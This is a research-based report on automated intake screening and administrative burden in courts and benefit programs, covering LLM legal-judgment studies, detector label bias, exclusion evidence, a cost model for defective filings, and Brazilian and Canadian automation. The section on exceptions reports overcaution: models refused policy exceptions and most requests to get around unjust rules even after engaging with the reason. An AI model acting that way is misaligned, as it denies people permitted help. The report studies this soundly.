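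OpenAI's GPT-5 gave the expected answer in all 200 runs, while the judges did so 52% of the time. Neither favored the sympathetic party. The judges seem to have disliked the cap, since only 31% of them applied it, although 46% should have. They had only 50 minutes and no law clerks, so they may well do better in real cases.

Other models varied widely.

| Model | Runs with the expected answer |
|---|---|
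| GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 90% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| GPT-4.1, Llama 4 Scout | 50% |

GPT-4.1 scored 50% because it always followed the standard and never the rule. It apparently applied the law of the parties' home state regardless of which court it was supposed to be in. A model can therefore apply the wrong rule with complete consistency. A screening model could make a similar mistake by applying a common requirement where a court has an unusual local one.

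Posner and Saran doubt that the South Dakota standard has only one right answer. It lists several factors, including the state where the injury happened, and some judges gave sensible reasons for preferring that state's law. Part of the gap between GPT-5 and the judges may therefore be legitimate discretion that the researchers counted as error.

GPT-5's perfect score is less reassuring for the same reason. It gave the same kind of answer in all 100 South Dakota runs, in effect turning a standard into a rule. A programmed check at least requires someone to choose the cutoff, which others can find in the code. A language model can make a flexible test rigid without anyone choosing a cutoff, and a court may not notice.

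GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro date from 2025, and stronger models have since replaced them. The more advanced models in this experiment followed the law more closely, but that does not establish how current models would decide.

### The letter and the purpose of a rule

Sympathy was legally irrelevant in both court experiments, but a rule's purpose often matters to its interpretation. *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models* (Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan, 2025) tested whether models take purpose into account. One of its rules bans dogs from a restaurant to prevent unruly pets from disturbing customers. The wording excludes a blind man's well-trained guide dog, which does not defeat the purpose, but allows a naughty pet monkey, which does.

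In the first experiment, 115 people and four models rated how far they agreed that someone had broken such a rule. Each model did the task 240 times. Half the participants and model runs got scenarios from earlier published research, and the other half got new ones written after the models' training had ended. The rule's wording and purpose both affected the answers of the people and every model, even in the new scenarios, so the models were not just repeating published answers.

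Nunes and colleagues then tested four smaller, cheaper models, which they thought were more likely to be used for large volumes of legal decisions. The models' average ratings still closely tracked people's, with a median correlation of 0.91, where 1 is a perfect correlation. But breaking a rule's wording consistently affected the models' ratings more than defeating its purpose did.

The most relevant cases for intake screening are those where someone breaks a rule's wording but not its purpose, as Bette Eakin did by leaving the date off her ballot envelope. In a separate experiment, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus classified such cases as violations 89% to 98% of the time, depending on whether the instructions mentioned a short deadline or time to reflect. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro did so 54% to 70% of the time. If an agency rejected submissions based on such classifications, its choice of model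 could greatly change how many people it turned away.

More reasoning did not make most models noticeably more or less literal. Nunes and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, at low, medium and high reasoning effort. Claude Sonnet 5 gave somewhat less weight to the wording at higher effort, but GPT-5.5 showed no significant change. In an earlier study, by contrast, people were more literal when they had to wait 15 seconds before answering than when they had to answer within four.

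These results do not contradict Posner and Saran's, because a model can ignore a defendant's remorse and still consider why a restaurant bans dogs. However, Nunes and colleagues asked only whether someone had broken the rule. Their results therefore do not show whether a model would reject a defective filing, since a clerk can agree that a filing lacks a required cover sheet and still accept it.

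### Recognizing a reason and acting on it

*Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (2025) tests models on a decision closer to the clerk's, whether to make an exception to a policy. Without further training, the models overwhelmingly refused to make one. Training them on human decisions together with full explanations helped most. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash then agreed more closely with people, even in scenarios unlike those in the training. A court could try something similar by having clerks record why they excused a defect and training a model on those records, although the model would also learn any unfairness in the clerks' decisions.

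Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, found that models were similarly reluctant to help users break rules that were unjust, absurd or open to a justified exception. They used an AI model to write 1,290 requests, including a control group in which the rule was fair, and sent them to 18 model configurations. The models refused 75.4% of the requests in which the rule did not deserve compliance. The models engaged with the reason against the rule in 57.5% of cases, but often still declined to help.

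Helping someone evade a rule is different from screening a form, since a court can authorize its software to excuse defects. The requests also excluded lawful remedies such as a complaint, so the refusal rate does not show whether a chatbot would help someone appeal a rejection. But GPT-4o did something similar in the war crimes case when it mentioned the defendant's remorse and set it aside, so a written explanation that mentions an applicant's hospital stay is weak evidence that the stay affected the decision. A better test is to remove the hospital stay from the submission and see whether the decision changes.

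Some evidence suggests that models can adopt a different approach to the law when they receive a detailed description of it. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked ten recent models to predict how US Supreme Court justices had answered the main question in 110 cases. The models did not see the justice's name, but received a profile based on the justice's past opinions, which covered 14 points, including the weight the justice gave to a law's text or its purpose.

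Each case had one majority opinion and one dissent with the opposite answer, so a model without a profile would be right exactly half the time. With the profiles, average accuracy rose to 61.7%, ranging from 51.5% for GPT-5.6 Luna to 71.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Without a profile, the models nearly always sided with the majority, so their average accuracy on dissents was only 9%. The profiles raised it to 41%. The failed instructions to GPT-4o suggest that it is also easier to get a model to predict a purpose-minded judge's answer than to decide as such a judge would.

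### How training labels can make a detector too strict

An agency may prefer to avoid such judgments by using a model only to detect defects. The model would report whether a signature is legible, and a fixed rule would reject the form if the signature is illegible. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) showed that dividing the task this way can lead to harsher decisions than a person would make.

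The researchers invented four simple codes, covering office or school clothing, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and online comments. Each code banned three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. For each code, the researchers collected 2,000 images or short texts. One group of online workers said whether each feature was present, without seeing the code. The researchers counted a violation if a worker found any of the three features. Another group saw the code and said whether the item broke it. Twenty people from each group labeled each item.

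The two methods should have given the same results, since an item broke the code only if it had a banned feature. But the workers who labeled features produced more violations in all four settings. The average gap was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. The gap persisted when the researchers told the first group what the setting was, for example that the clothes were for an office or school.

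Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give others the benefit of the doubt when a decision could harm them. Calling a medium-sized dog "large" is harmless, but saying that it breaks the building's rules could make someone lose a pet. The two groups disagreed most about ambiguous items. Up to 63% of the meals whose features had divided the workers received significantly different labels from the two groups, compared with 38% of all meals.

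The researchers then trained image and text models on each set of labels and compared their output with people's direct judgments of violations. Models trained on the feature labels were less accurate and more often predicted violations where people saw none. The loss of accuracy was about as large as the loss from discarding 50% to 95% of the training data.

A court could reproduce this mistake when it builds a detector for illegible signatures. Suppose it has 1,000 scans with faint signatures. Workers who are asked "Is this signature hard to read?" answer yes for 300, while clerks who are asked "Should the court refuse this filing because of the signature?" answer yes for 180. A model that copied the workers perfectly would reject at least 120 filings that the clerks would accept. It would appear to make no mistakes if the court tested it against more of the workers' labels. The court would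 find the problem only by testing the model against the clerks' decisions.

The same thing could happen without special training. A developer might ask a general-purpose language model whether a feature is present and let a second program reject the filing, much as tasks are split between the Tarrant County robots. Balagopalan and colleagues did not test language models used this way, so the size of any gap is uncertain.

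The findings matter less for defects people will rarely disagree about, such as an empty signature box, than for those that leave room for judgment, such as a faint scan, an unclear date or a nearly complete form. The labelers were online workers, not court staff, and experienced clerks might be less generous. Labels taken from clerks' past rejections would avoid confusing the description of a defect with the decision about what to do about it, but they could pass on the clerks' biases.

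### When the content stays the same but the presentation changes

The result of a fixed check at least does not depend on how well someone writes, whereas a language model takes in the wording, tone and layout of the whole submission, any of which might affect its answer. Nunes and colleagues varied the instructions to the models and reversed the rating scale. Both changes had some effect, but the wording and purpose of the rule mattered in every version.

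Harder legal questions can produce less stable answers. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran cite a 2025 study in which Blair-Stanek and Van Durme asked models which side should win invented disputes. Some models gave inconsistent answers to the same question in up to half of the cases, even on the setting meant to minimize randomness. If an intake screen were this inconsistent, a rejected filing could pass when resubmitted unchanged. That would favor people who know they can resubmit and have time to do so before the deadline.

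Researchers have not established how much dialect or non-native English changes a screening model's decisions. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) offers a way to test this. It alters the gender, writing style or format of patient descriptions to compare how models and clinicians respond to details that should not affect treatment. A welfare agency could do the same with a letter explaining a late form, writing it in standard English, in a regional dialect and with mistakes typical of a non-native speaker. The facts and attached proof would be identical, so any difference in the results would come from the presentation.

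Language models could also help people whose submissions are untidy. A fixed check may reject a date typed into the wrong box, while a model that reads the whole page could find it there. The experiments on legal judgment provide little evidence about this ability because they used clean text. In intake screening, many mistakes happen before the model applies a rule, when software misreads a bad photo or a clerk files a page under the wrong case, and a model that applies the rule perfectly will still reject the applicant if it never receives the page.

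GPT-5's 200 correct answers came from eight versions of one dispute, so they show that it was consistent on that dispute, not that it would be right about 200 different filings. A court could estimate how well a model would screen filings by running it and the fixed check on the same large sample of past submissions and comparing both sets of results with its clerks' decisions.

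## Who is excluded

Some people are more likely than others to miss a deadline, choose the wrong code or have a name that differs between records. The table compares the cases by type of defect. A link between a group and a defect is "measured" if someone has compared groups in data, and "inferred" if it rests on individual accounts or on how the check works.

| Defect | Main cases | People it tends to catch | Evidence |
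|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong filing code, fee type or file format | Courts in Illinois and California | People without a lawyer, computer or scanner | Inferred from interviews with court navigators and a survey of filers |
| Missed letter, interview or deadline | Benefits in Indiana and Nebraska | People who are ill, move often or work irregular hours | Measured in Indiana for low income and disability; inferred for moving and working hours |
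| Name differs from an older record | Voter roll in West Bengal | People whose names have several English spellings | Inferred from how the matching works; a large disparity for Muslims is measured |
| Surname changed on marriage | Voter roll in West Bengal | Women | Inferred, with little support from the counts |
| Missing date on an envelope | Ballots in Pennsylvania | People with poor sight | Inferred from one voter's case |

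The evidence is weakest for court filing, although court records usually show whether a filer has a lawyer.

Digital Government Hub's *SNAP Experiences Summary* (2025) lists several reasons people fail to renew food stamps on time. The agency may send the notice to an old address or write it unclearly, the person may have trouble getting documents or completing the interview, or the agency itself may be late. People who move often are more likely to have notices sent to an old address, but the list does not show how much more often they lose benefits.

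In West Bengal, women who married seem to have lost their place on the roll more because their address changed than because their name did, though a link between changed surnames and rejection is plausible. In England, court staff see divorce applications in which a name does not match the marriage certificate, according to the Ministry of Justice's *HMCTS Reform Digital Services Evaluation* (2025). Staff can usually confirm the right name and correct it themselves, so the mismatch need not lead to a rejection.

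### Time costs and mental effort

Nichols and Zeckhauser's argument that hurdles deter the people with the least need depends on what a procedure demands of applicants. In an appendix to their study of disability benefits, Deshpande and Li show that the same sort of model can give the opposite result if applying takes mental effort instead of time.

Suppose, for example, that a benefit is worth $80 to each of two people, one of whom can earn $20 an hour and the other $8. If applying means queuing for five hours, the better-paid person loses $100 in earnings and the other loses $40, so only the lower-paid person applies. If the agency replaces the queue with a complicated form, the result is reversed. The better-paid person reads well, finishes in two hours and loses $40, while the other needs 15 hours and loses $120, so only the better-paid person applies.

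Theory alone therefore cannot settle whether hurdles deter the right people, so economists have tested this question by studying cases where applying became harder or easier for some people but not others.

### When Social Security offices closed

The US Social Security Administration runs two disability programs, one for people with a work history and one for people with low incomes and few assets. Its local offices help people with the long application forms, but examiners at state agencies make the medical decisions. Closing an office therefore makes it harder to apply but doesn't change who qualifies.

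Deshpande and Li (2019), in *Who Is Screened Out?*, used office closings to measure the effect of a hurdle to applying. They compared areas that lost their nearest office with areas that lost theirs several years later, before and after each closing. Applications fell by 10% and the number of people awarded benefits fell by 16%. Each affected zip code had 3.3 fewer applications and 2.6 fewer awards per quarter. About four in five of the missing applications would therefore have succeeded, compared with roughly 55% of applications in the comparison areas.

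| Applicants | Fall in applications |
|---|---|
| Never approved | 5% |
| Approved only on appeal | 34% |
| Approved at first, condition might improve | 17% |
| Approved at first, condition not expected to improve | 3% |
| Left high school without a diploma | 14% |
| High school graduates | 7% |
| College graduates | 5% |
| Earned up to $5,000 a year before applying | 11% |
| Earned more than $25,000 a year before applying | 4% |

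The closings mainly deterred people with moderately severe conditions, who qualified but often had to fight for approval. People with the most severe conditions mostly kept applying. According to the Becker Friedman Institute, a research center at the University of Chicago, the researchers suggest that these people may have been too ill to do much else with their time. Applications also seemed to fall more among people who did not speak English, but the estimates are too imprecise to establish a difference.

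Deshpande and Li attribute only 4% of the decline in applications to longer drives, 54% to crowding at the remaining offices, and the rest to other burdens of switching offices. Yet the average wait for walk-ins rose by less than five minutes, and offices took about three days longer to process an application. Lost time alone would explain so large a decline only if applicants valued an hour at $100, although they had earned about $15,000 a year on average. It seems more likely that many people gave up because they could not get help when they needed it, or because a small delay put them off.

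Deshpande and Li estimate that the 118 closings cost society 5.4 times what they saved, a net loss of $1.2 billion. This estimate assumes the government's own standard of who deserves benefits. If only people with the most severe conditions count as deserving, the estimate becomes a net benefit, because the closings hardly affected those people and reduced the number of others the government paid.

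### Help with food stamp applications

An experiment in Pennsylvania produced nearly the opposite result. In *Take-Up and Targeting*, Finkelstein and Notowidigdo (2019) studied about 30,000 people aged 60 or over who were not on food stamps but probably qualified because they were on Medicaid. They randomly divided these people into three equal groups. The control group got nothing. The information group got a letter and a reminder postcard saying that they probably qualified and giving the state's phone number. The assistance group got almost the same letter, but with the number of a nonprofit, Benefits Data Trust, whose staff filled in the application and helped collect the documents.

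After nine months, 6% of the control group had enrolled, compared with 11% of the information group and 18% of the assistance group. The letters alone cost about $20 per additional person enrolled, and letters with assistance cost about $60. Leaving out the reminder postcard reduced the effect of the letter by about a fifth, so some people had probably forgotten.

The people who enrolled because of the letters or the assistance were less needy than those who enrolled without either. They qualified for smaller benefits, which means they had higher incomes, and they had fewer hospital visits and chronic diseases. They were also more likely to be white and to speak English as their main language. This supports Nichols and Zeckhauser, because it suggests the usual hurdles had been keeping out people with less need.

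There are two reasons for caution. First, about 75% of applications succeeded in all three groups, so the additional applicants were no less likely to qualify, and they were still poor. Second, about 70% of the people who got a letter never called, and they looked needier than the callers on all the same measures. A mailed offer of help doesn't reach people who don't open it, and the results might have been very different if the experiment had reached the people who never called.

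### Missed interviews

Food stamp recipients in San Francisco have to complete an interview with a caseworker when they renew. Homonoff and Somerville (2020), in *Program Recertification Costs*, studied about 40,000 renewals there between 2014 and 2016. The county assigned interview dates in rotation. With 20 dates, for example, cases 1, 21 and 41 on the list got the earliest one. Everyone had to finish by the last day of the month, whatever their interview date, so a person with an early date had more than four weeks to reschedule a missed interview, while a person with a late one might have only a few days.

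People with interview dates at the end of the month were 10 percentage points less likely to renew than people with dates at the start, a drop of 22%. The interview date does not affect whether someone is eligible, so some of the people who failed to renew still qualified.

Judging by the size of their benefits, people who lost their food stamps because of a late date were about as needy as the average recipient, so the hurdle did not help direct food stamps to those who needed them most. About three-quarters were back on the program within weeks, but a quarter stayed off for more than a year. The average loss was $550 over the year, and people who stayed off could lose up to about $2,000. The county also paid more, since handling a case that drops out and comes back can cost up to twice as much as an ordinary renewal.

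The date did not affect whether people turned up for the original interview, only whether they completed one before the deadline. Homonoff and Somerville conclude that many people had forgotten the appointment or never knew about it, and they find signs that early voicemails and texts partly offset the effect of a late date. That explains why the interview requirement sorted people so badly, since forgetting an appointment probably has little to do with need.

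In Los Angeles in 2018 and 2019, 33.7% of new food stamp applications failed because of a missed interview and 8.3% because of missing proof of income, according to the NBER paper *SNAP Eligibility Enforcement and Program Adoption*. Only 6.5% failed because the applicant was found ineligible, and 43.5% succeeded.

Giannella, Homonoff and colleagues (2024), in *Administrative Burden and Procedural Denials*, tested a remedy in an experiment with 65,000 applicants in Los Angeles, giving some of them access to flexible interviews they could start themselves. Approvals rose by six percentage points, early approvals doubled, and long-term participation rose by more than two points.

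This experiment provides a minimum estimate of false rejections, which an agency's ordinary records cannot do. The income rules were the same for everyone, so the additional people approved must have been eligible, apart from any mistakes by the county. About six in every 100 applicants would therefore have been rejected only because the interview was inflexible. The true number of false rejections is probably higher, since flexible interviews cannot help everyone who misses an interview. The long-term gain was smaller than six percentage points, probably in part because some rejected applicants applied again.

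In *The Financial Consequences of Being Denied Benefit Access*, Homonoff, Lee and Meckel (2025) linked people in the San Francisco and Los Angeles studies to their credit records. Procedural denials increased debt and late payments and lowered credit scores. This suggests that many people who missed an interview could not easily have managed without food stamps.

### Why the findings differ

The difference arises partly because people faced the hurdle at different stages. The older people in Pennsylvania had not applied for food stamps, and some may have decided that a small benefit was not worth the trouble. People renewing in San Francisco had already shown that they wanted the benefit by applying for it and using it. Wu and Meyer found both patterns in one Indiana program, where automation kept better-off people from joining and removed poorer people at renewal.

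Who is excluded also depends on the type of hurdle. Deshpande and Li describe an Indonesian experiment by Alatas and colleagues in which some households had to apply in person for a welfare program instead of being enrolled automatically. This mostly screened out households with higher incomes, as one would expect if the main burden was time. Disability applicants have to give details of treatment, medical tests and work history, so those who lose help with the forms face a task that is difficult as well as long. Attending an interview takes little time and is not difficult, but the applicant has to remember it.

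In *Human Capital and Administrative Burden*, Christensen, Aarøe and colleagues (2019) offer an explanation for why hard tasks can exclude the neediest. The same form is a greater burden for people with weaker executive functioning, the mental abilities used to plan, concentrate and keep track of several things. Poverty, illness and old age can all reduce these abilities, and they are also common reasons for needing help from the state. The paper presents a model with illustrative examples, which make the idea plausible but don't show how large the effect is. The disability study fits the model to some extent, since the closings deterred people with little education most, but education is only a rough guide to executive functioning.

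*Is economics changing its mind about administrative burdens?*, by Moynihan, similarly distinguishes burdens that are merely tedious from those that are complex. People with more education, money, free time and reliable internet access are better at overcoming complex ones. Moynihan gives the example of voting in the United States, where rich and poor people vote at the same rate once they are registered, so the gap in turnout between them comes from registration.

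The studies also measure need differently. Deshpande and Li could use the severity of a person's disability as well as income and education, while Homonoff and Somerville relied on benefit size in their San Francisco study. A household where someone is ill can be in unusual difficulty and still qualify for only an average benefit, so the San Francisco study may have missed some differences in need.

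The claim that hurdles deter the people with the least need has some support when people are deciding whether to apply and the main burden is time. It has much less support for complicated forms and missed appointments, which cause many formal rejections. Even where the claim holds, many of the people the hurdle keeps out are eligible.

### Online forms that prevent mistakes

Automation can also let more people through. One example is England's online divorce service, since the paper process had rejected many petitions over trivial mistakes. An official named Lennon, who had once processed divorce petitions, told a forum that about four in ten went back to the applicant because of an error, the Law Gazette reported. Often, applicants or even their lawyers had not copied the place of marriage word for word from the marriage certificate. Lennon objected that the court had both documents anyway,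 and estimated that staff spent about 13,000 hours checking and returning petitions.

HM Courts and Tribunals Service (HMCTS), the courts agency for England and Wales, built an online divorce application form and tested new versions on groups of users every two weeks. It started a limited pilot in July 2017. HMCTS's *Online divorce application national rollout will be just the beginning* (2018) reports that 40% of paper applications were rejected, compared with around 7% of online applications at the start of the pilot and less than 1% by May 2018.

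The early users had chosen to apply online and may have been more confident or had simpler cases, so the first drop probably overstates the benefit of the form. The later drop from 7% to below 1% is more convincing because it happened within the online service while HMCTS was changing the form in response to feedback. The form checks for errors and missing fields while the applicant can still correct them. Users also told the Ministry of Justice's researchers that reviewing their answers before submitting them was easier online than on paper.

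The ministry's later evaluation could not confirm the low rejection rate, because the case system does not count mistakes. In a survey of 1,809 members of the public who had used the service, 4% said they had made a mistake or left something out. Staff, however, said that mistakes by the public were quite common. Both can be true, since people often don't notice their mistakes, and staff could correct most of them without sending the application back. The online service therefore succeeds partly because staff can excuse a defect, as clerks at a counter used to do.

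A simpler law may also have helped. In April 2022, England and Wales stopped requiring people to give a reason for divorce. The share of users who reported mistakes was 6% under the old law and 3% under the new one.

People in difficult circumstances, such as serious debt, domestic abuse or unstable housing, found each stage about as easy as other users did. By 2022, more than 90% of people without lawyers were applying online. But only 4% of online users got digital support from HMCTS, while another 15% wanted it and did not get it. An easy form can also make it too easy to take a serious step. One person whose spouse had filed for divorce ticked a box agreeing not to contest it, then found they could not undo this.

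An online form cannot replace personal help for everyone. After Social Security offices closed, online disability applications rose by 14%, mostly among high school graduates. Since only 7.5% of applicants had been filing online, the increase equaled about 1% of all applications. Adult applications fell by 14% in the program for people with low incomes, which had no online application, and by 7% in the program that had one. People in the program with the online form were also better off on average, so the form may explain only part of the difference.

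### People who leave no record

The survey of divorce users excluded people who had avoided the online service. Neither the survey nor the rejection rate counted people who opened the form, failed to understand it and gave up. The Illinois survey of court filers had the same gap. A form can therefore appear to become easier because the people who find it hardest stop using it.

Demographic information is also incomplete, even for people who do apply. English courts ask applicants about their age, ethnicity, disability and language, but answering is voluntary. Pilling, Hepner and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *HMCTS Reform Evaluation Thematic Report* that nobody can compare online and paper applicants in the divorce service, because only online applicants get the questions.

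They could make the comparison for probate, the process of getting legal authority to deal with a dead person's property.

| Probate applicants who answered the questions | Applied online |
|---|---|
| Main language is English or Welsh | 87% |
| Another main language | 80% |
| White | 87% |
| Asian or Asian British | 81% |
| Black, African, Caribbean or Black British | 78% |
| Not disabled | 87% |
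| Disability limits daily activities a lot | 81% |
| Aged 45 to 54 | 90% |
| Aged 85 or over | 77% |

These gaps may come partly from difficulty with the online form, but some estates are too complicated for it. Pilling and colleagues suggest, for instance, that people whose first language is not English may be more likely to deal with property overseas. In appeals over social security benefits, the gap between language groups was only one percentage point. All these figures show only which route people took, not whose applications the courts rejected.

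Many people never start filling in a form. Pilling and colleagues also describe a survey of 10,323 adults in England and Wales, in which three-quarters of those with a legal problem did not at first recognize it as a legal matter. Among people with little confidence in their ability to use the legal system, 13% did not know that they could make a claim, compared with 5% of confident people.

Benefit agencies can see part of the problem when people return to a program. A study for the US Department of Agriculture estimated that 17% to 28% of households on food stamps in selected states left the program and returned within four months during a given year, according to Digital Government Hub. Many were probably eligible throughout. Eligible people who never return lose the most, but agency records don't distinguish them from people who left because they found better jobs.

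Online systems could record how many people start a form and on which page they stop, which was impossible on paper. An unfinished form would not show whether the person gave up, applied by phone or realized that they did not qualify, so the agency would have to ask a sample of these people. To find those who never started, it could use data matching, which is also used to flag people for removal. Like Finkelstein and Notowidigdo, it could look for people who are enrolled in one program and probably qualify for another.

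## How to weigh compliance with form against access

An office that overlooked every defect would exclude fewer eligible people, but it would also let in some bad claims and have to correct the paperwork itself. One way to decide whether to reject a defective submission is to compare the harm rejection would do with the risk and staff time involved in admitting the submission and fixing the defect.

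### A cost comparison

Suppose the office rejects all defective submissions, and a share q of them contain good claims. Of the people with good claims, a share r fix the defect, and each loses k in time and trouble. The rest give up or miss the deadline, and each loses L. Rejection therefore causes an average loss of q[(1 − r)L + rk] per defective submission.

If the office admits the submissions instead, staff spend h fixing each defect. Bad claims get in too, and each costs A, such as a judge's time or a wrong payment. But a share s of the people with bad claims would have cured the defect and got in anyway, so admitting everyone adds only the cost of the others. Rejection is therefore worthwhile only if:

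q[(1 − r)L + rk] < (1 − q)(1 − s)A + h

The table works through four cases with invented values. In all of them L is 5,000, k is 50, A is 2,000 and h is 40.

| Case | q | r | s | Cost of rejecting | Cost of admitting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most claims are good | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1,624 | 200 | Admit |
| Most claims are bad | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 101.5 | 800 | Reject |
| Most are good, and good claimants cure easily | 0.8 | 0.98 | 0.6 | 119.2 | 200 | Reject |
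| Most are good, and everyone cures easily | 0.8 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 119.2 | 48 | Admit |

With the cure rates in the first two cases, the office should reject defective submissions only if fewer than about 30% of them have merit. In the third case, a strict rule is defensible because nearly everyone with a good claim corrects the mistake, provided that people with bad claims do so less often. In the fourth case, people with bad claims correct it just as often, so the check keeps almost nobody out and mostly creates work.

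### Estimating the values

Food stamp renewals in San Francisco give a rough idea of q and r. NBER reports that about half of all cases failed to renew, and that 94% of those had earnings below the limit. Half of the people who failed to renew were back on the program within months. These figures alone could mean that only half of those who failed were eligible and all of them returned, or that nearly all were eligible and almost half of them never came back.

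The random interview dates help narrow this down. Among people who failed only because their interview was late in the month, about three-quarters returned. If other eligible people returned at the same rate, r was about 0.75 and q about two-thirds. That is well above 30%, although the 30% comes from invented costs.

A rejected applicant can lose much more than the time it takes to fill in a form. Homonoff and colleagues note that people in San Francisco who reapplied after a failed renewal got no benefits for the gap, and food stamps average $332 a month per household. If k in the third case were 332 instead of 50, rejection would cost about 340, and admitting everyone would again be better.

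People who are shut out can lose more than the benefit itself. Homonoff and colleagues followed Los Angeles applicants who got food stamps only because of the more flexible interviews. After three years, their credit card balances were almost $2,000 lower than they would otherwise have been. In San Francisco, each additional successful renewal raised the chance of being on Medicaid a year later by 37 percentage points, so a person who misses one interview can lose more than one benefit.

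Failing to pay a benefit to eligible people is a harm because legislators have already decided that they should have it, even though an economist might object that society loses nothing when the government keeps the money. The resulting debt and lost health coverage are additional harms.

### What the comparison leaves out

The formula adds up everyone's costs, so a large enough saving for the office could justify shutting out a few people completely. Rights exist partly to prevent that. The European Court of Human Rights' proportionality test, for instance, requires a restriction to leave the essence of access to a court intact, however much staff time it saves. Money is also a poor measure of L when a vote or a petition against an arrest is at stake.

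Averages can hide unequal burdens. Suppose 100 people with good claims file papers with a defect. Ninety have lawyers, and 99% of those cure the defect, but only 60% of the ten without lawyers do. The overall cure rate is 95%, yet about four of the five people who lose their claims have no lawyer. An office should therefore estimate r separately for the people most likely to struggle.

Admitting a defective filing may also harm the other party. A defendant who believes that the time limit has passed may throw away records or spend money set aside for the claim. If each defective filing a court admitted caused more than 1,424 of such harm, rejection would become the better choice even in the first case. This is a good reason to tell defendants promptly that a defective complaint has arrived, but a weaker reason to reject the complaint, since a defendant who knows about it can keep the records.

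The comparison also treats the number of defects as fixed. If people learn that an office will correct their mistakes, some may take less care, and h will add up. Law firms that file every day are more likely to do this than someone who files once in a lifetime. A court could charge frequent filers a small fee for corrections instead of putting their clients' claims at risk.

### Accepting now and correcting later

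Accepting a defective submission costs less if a later reviewer can still refuse it. In the second case, where 95% of claims are bad, the cost of admitting would fall from 800 to 78 if a judge could dismiss each bad claim at a cost of 100. Rejection costs 101.5, so the office should then admit even these submissions.

In US federal courts, Rule 5(d)(4) already bars clerks from refusing a filing solely because of a defect of form. States that delay enforcing Medicaid work requirements in 2027 will do something similar by keeping people enrolled while checking whether they comply. There is little published evidence on how much work such policies create. They suit ballots less well because a counted vote is final, but officials could keep a defective ballot in its envelope and give the voter a few days to correct the defect.

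An office that rejects a submission can still let a corrected version keep the original date. This reduces both k and L, because the person doesn't lose a month of benefits or a claim whose time limit has since passed. It adds almost no burden for the office unless someone else has relied on the deadline. The office should still set a time limit for corrections, so that the other side knows when the matter is closed.

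### Listing every defect and ignoring harmless ones

Each round of correction gives people another chance to drop out. Suppose a petition has three defects and 90% of people successfully answer any one letter. If the registry lists all three defects in one letter, 90% get through, compared with 73% if it sends three letters in turn. In the first case in the table, the cost of rejection would be 436 with one letter and about 1,113 with three, before counting the extra trouble.

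Junaid has proposed a single list for India's Supreme Court, but trials of the idea are hard to find. An office also has to name each defect clearly, or people will not know what to correct. Indiana's courts required the state's welfare agency to do this.

Some defects don't justify even a letter. A missing date on a Pennsylvania mail ballot is no evidence against the voter, so q is the share of qualified voters among everyone who mails a ballot, which is presumably close to 1. The missing date creates almost no work for the county, which doesn't need it, so even a few minutes of a voter's time is too much to ask. A chance to cure would help those voters, but dropping the requirement would help them more.

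### Discretion against consistency

To reduce the risk that clerks will waive defects unequally, an office can decide in advance which defects are harmless and list them. Software can then apply the list like any other rule. Arkansas partly does this with its short list of permitted reasons for rejecting a court filing. A fixed list also partly addresses the US Department of Justice's concern about judges weighing burdens against benefits case by case, since legislators or administrators can weigh them before anyone files.

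No list of exceptions will cover every case, so someone still has to decide what to do about, for example, an applicant who was in the hospital. Staff may use this discretion unequally, but that does less damage if they can use it only to excuse a defect and must record their reasons. Supervisors can then look for unfair patterns by comparing how often different groups get an exception, though this would not make the decisions equal.

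Brazil provides a rare comparison of refusals by staff and by software. Federal audit court auditors found that 13.2% of the applications that social security staff refused in 2023 had been wrongly refused, according to the news agency Folhapress. Among automated refusals between January and May 2024, 10.94% were wrong, and another 28.64% had inconsistencies that could have led to a wrong refusal.

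The agency gives staff the harder cases, so these figures do not show that software is the better judge. Staff also had production targets tied to their pay, and many felt managers valued speed much more than quality. Some who were unsure about a rule asked colleagues in a WhatsApp group because it was faster than official channels. Two people with the same problem could easily have received different answers. The agency said its own reviews had upheld 91.8% of nearly 30,000 decisions, but that figure appears to cover approvals as well as refusals.

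### Letting software approve but not refuse

The Brazilian agency, INSS, lets software refuse applications by itself. In the first half of 2025, its automated process decided 543,419 applications for six types of benefit and refused 280,231, a little over half. In INSS's *Automação da Análise dos Requerimentos de Benefícios* (2026), the agency's own auditors studied 261 refusals of social security benefits and found that 110 (42%) resulted from answers on the form that conflicted with the applicant's own attachments or with government records.

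In one case, a representative applied for a survivor's pension for an 11-year-old whose parent had died. The form asked, "What is your relationship to the deceased?" The representative answered about themselves, choosing "child over 21", and said no to a question about disability. The software refused the pension, even though the child's details were in the system. The auditors noted that people in such cases could get a proper review only by giving untrue answers.

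Other applicants answered that they had no documents to prove they had lived with the deceased, but then attached such documents in the correct field. The software acted on the answer without opening the files or sending the case to staff. It also refused a pension for a one-year-old because someone had answered yes to a question about whether the child was legally independent of the parents, had married or held a public job.

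The auditors seem to have sampled similar numbers of files from several types of benefit, so 42% is not an estimate for all automated refusals. Some applicants may also have been ineligible for other reasons. But a person reading the file would have noticed most of these contradictions. Brazil's comptroller general, CGU, had already warned in 2023 that new rules for automatic refusals carried a high risk of wrong decisions.

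The INSS process combines fixed rules with a tool that uses machine learning to find groups of similar cases suitable for automatic decisions. It had 536 active "scenarios" for these benefits, and the agency had no document describing them all. The mistakes in the examples came from badly worded questions and rules that treated the answers as correct, so a more advanced model might not have prevented them.

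Canada's immigration department (IRCC) uses software to sort visitor visa applications and approve the eligibility part of straightforward ones. According to IRCC's *Question Period Note* (2026), a briefing for its minister, no automated system can refuse an application or recommend a refusal. Everything the software does not approve goes to an officer, and the department trains officers to understand that this alone does not make an application suspect. IRCC (2022) promised the same policy when it extended the system to visitor visa applications from every country.

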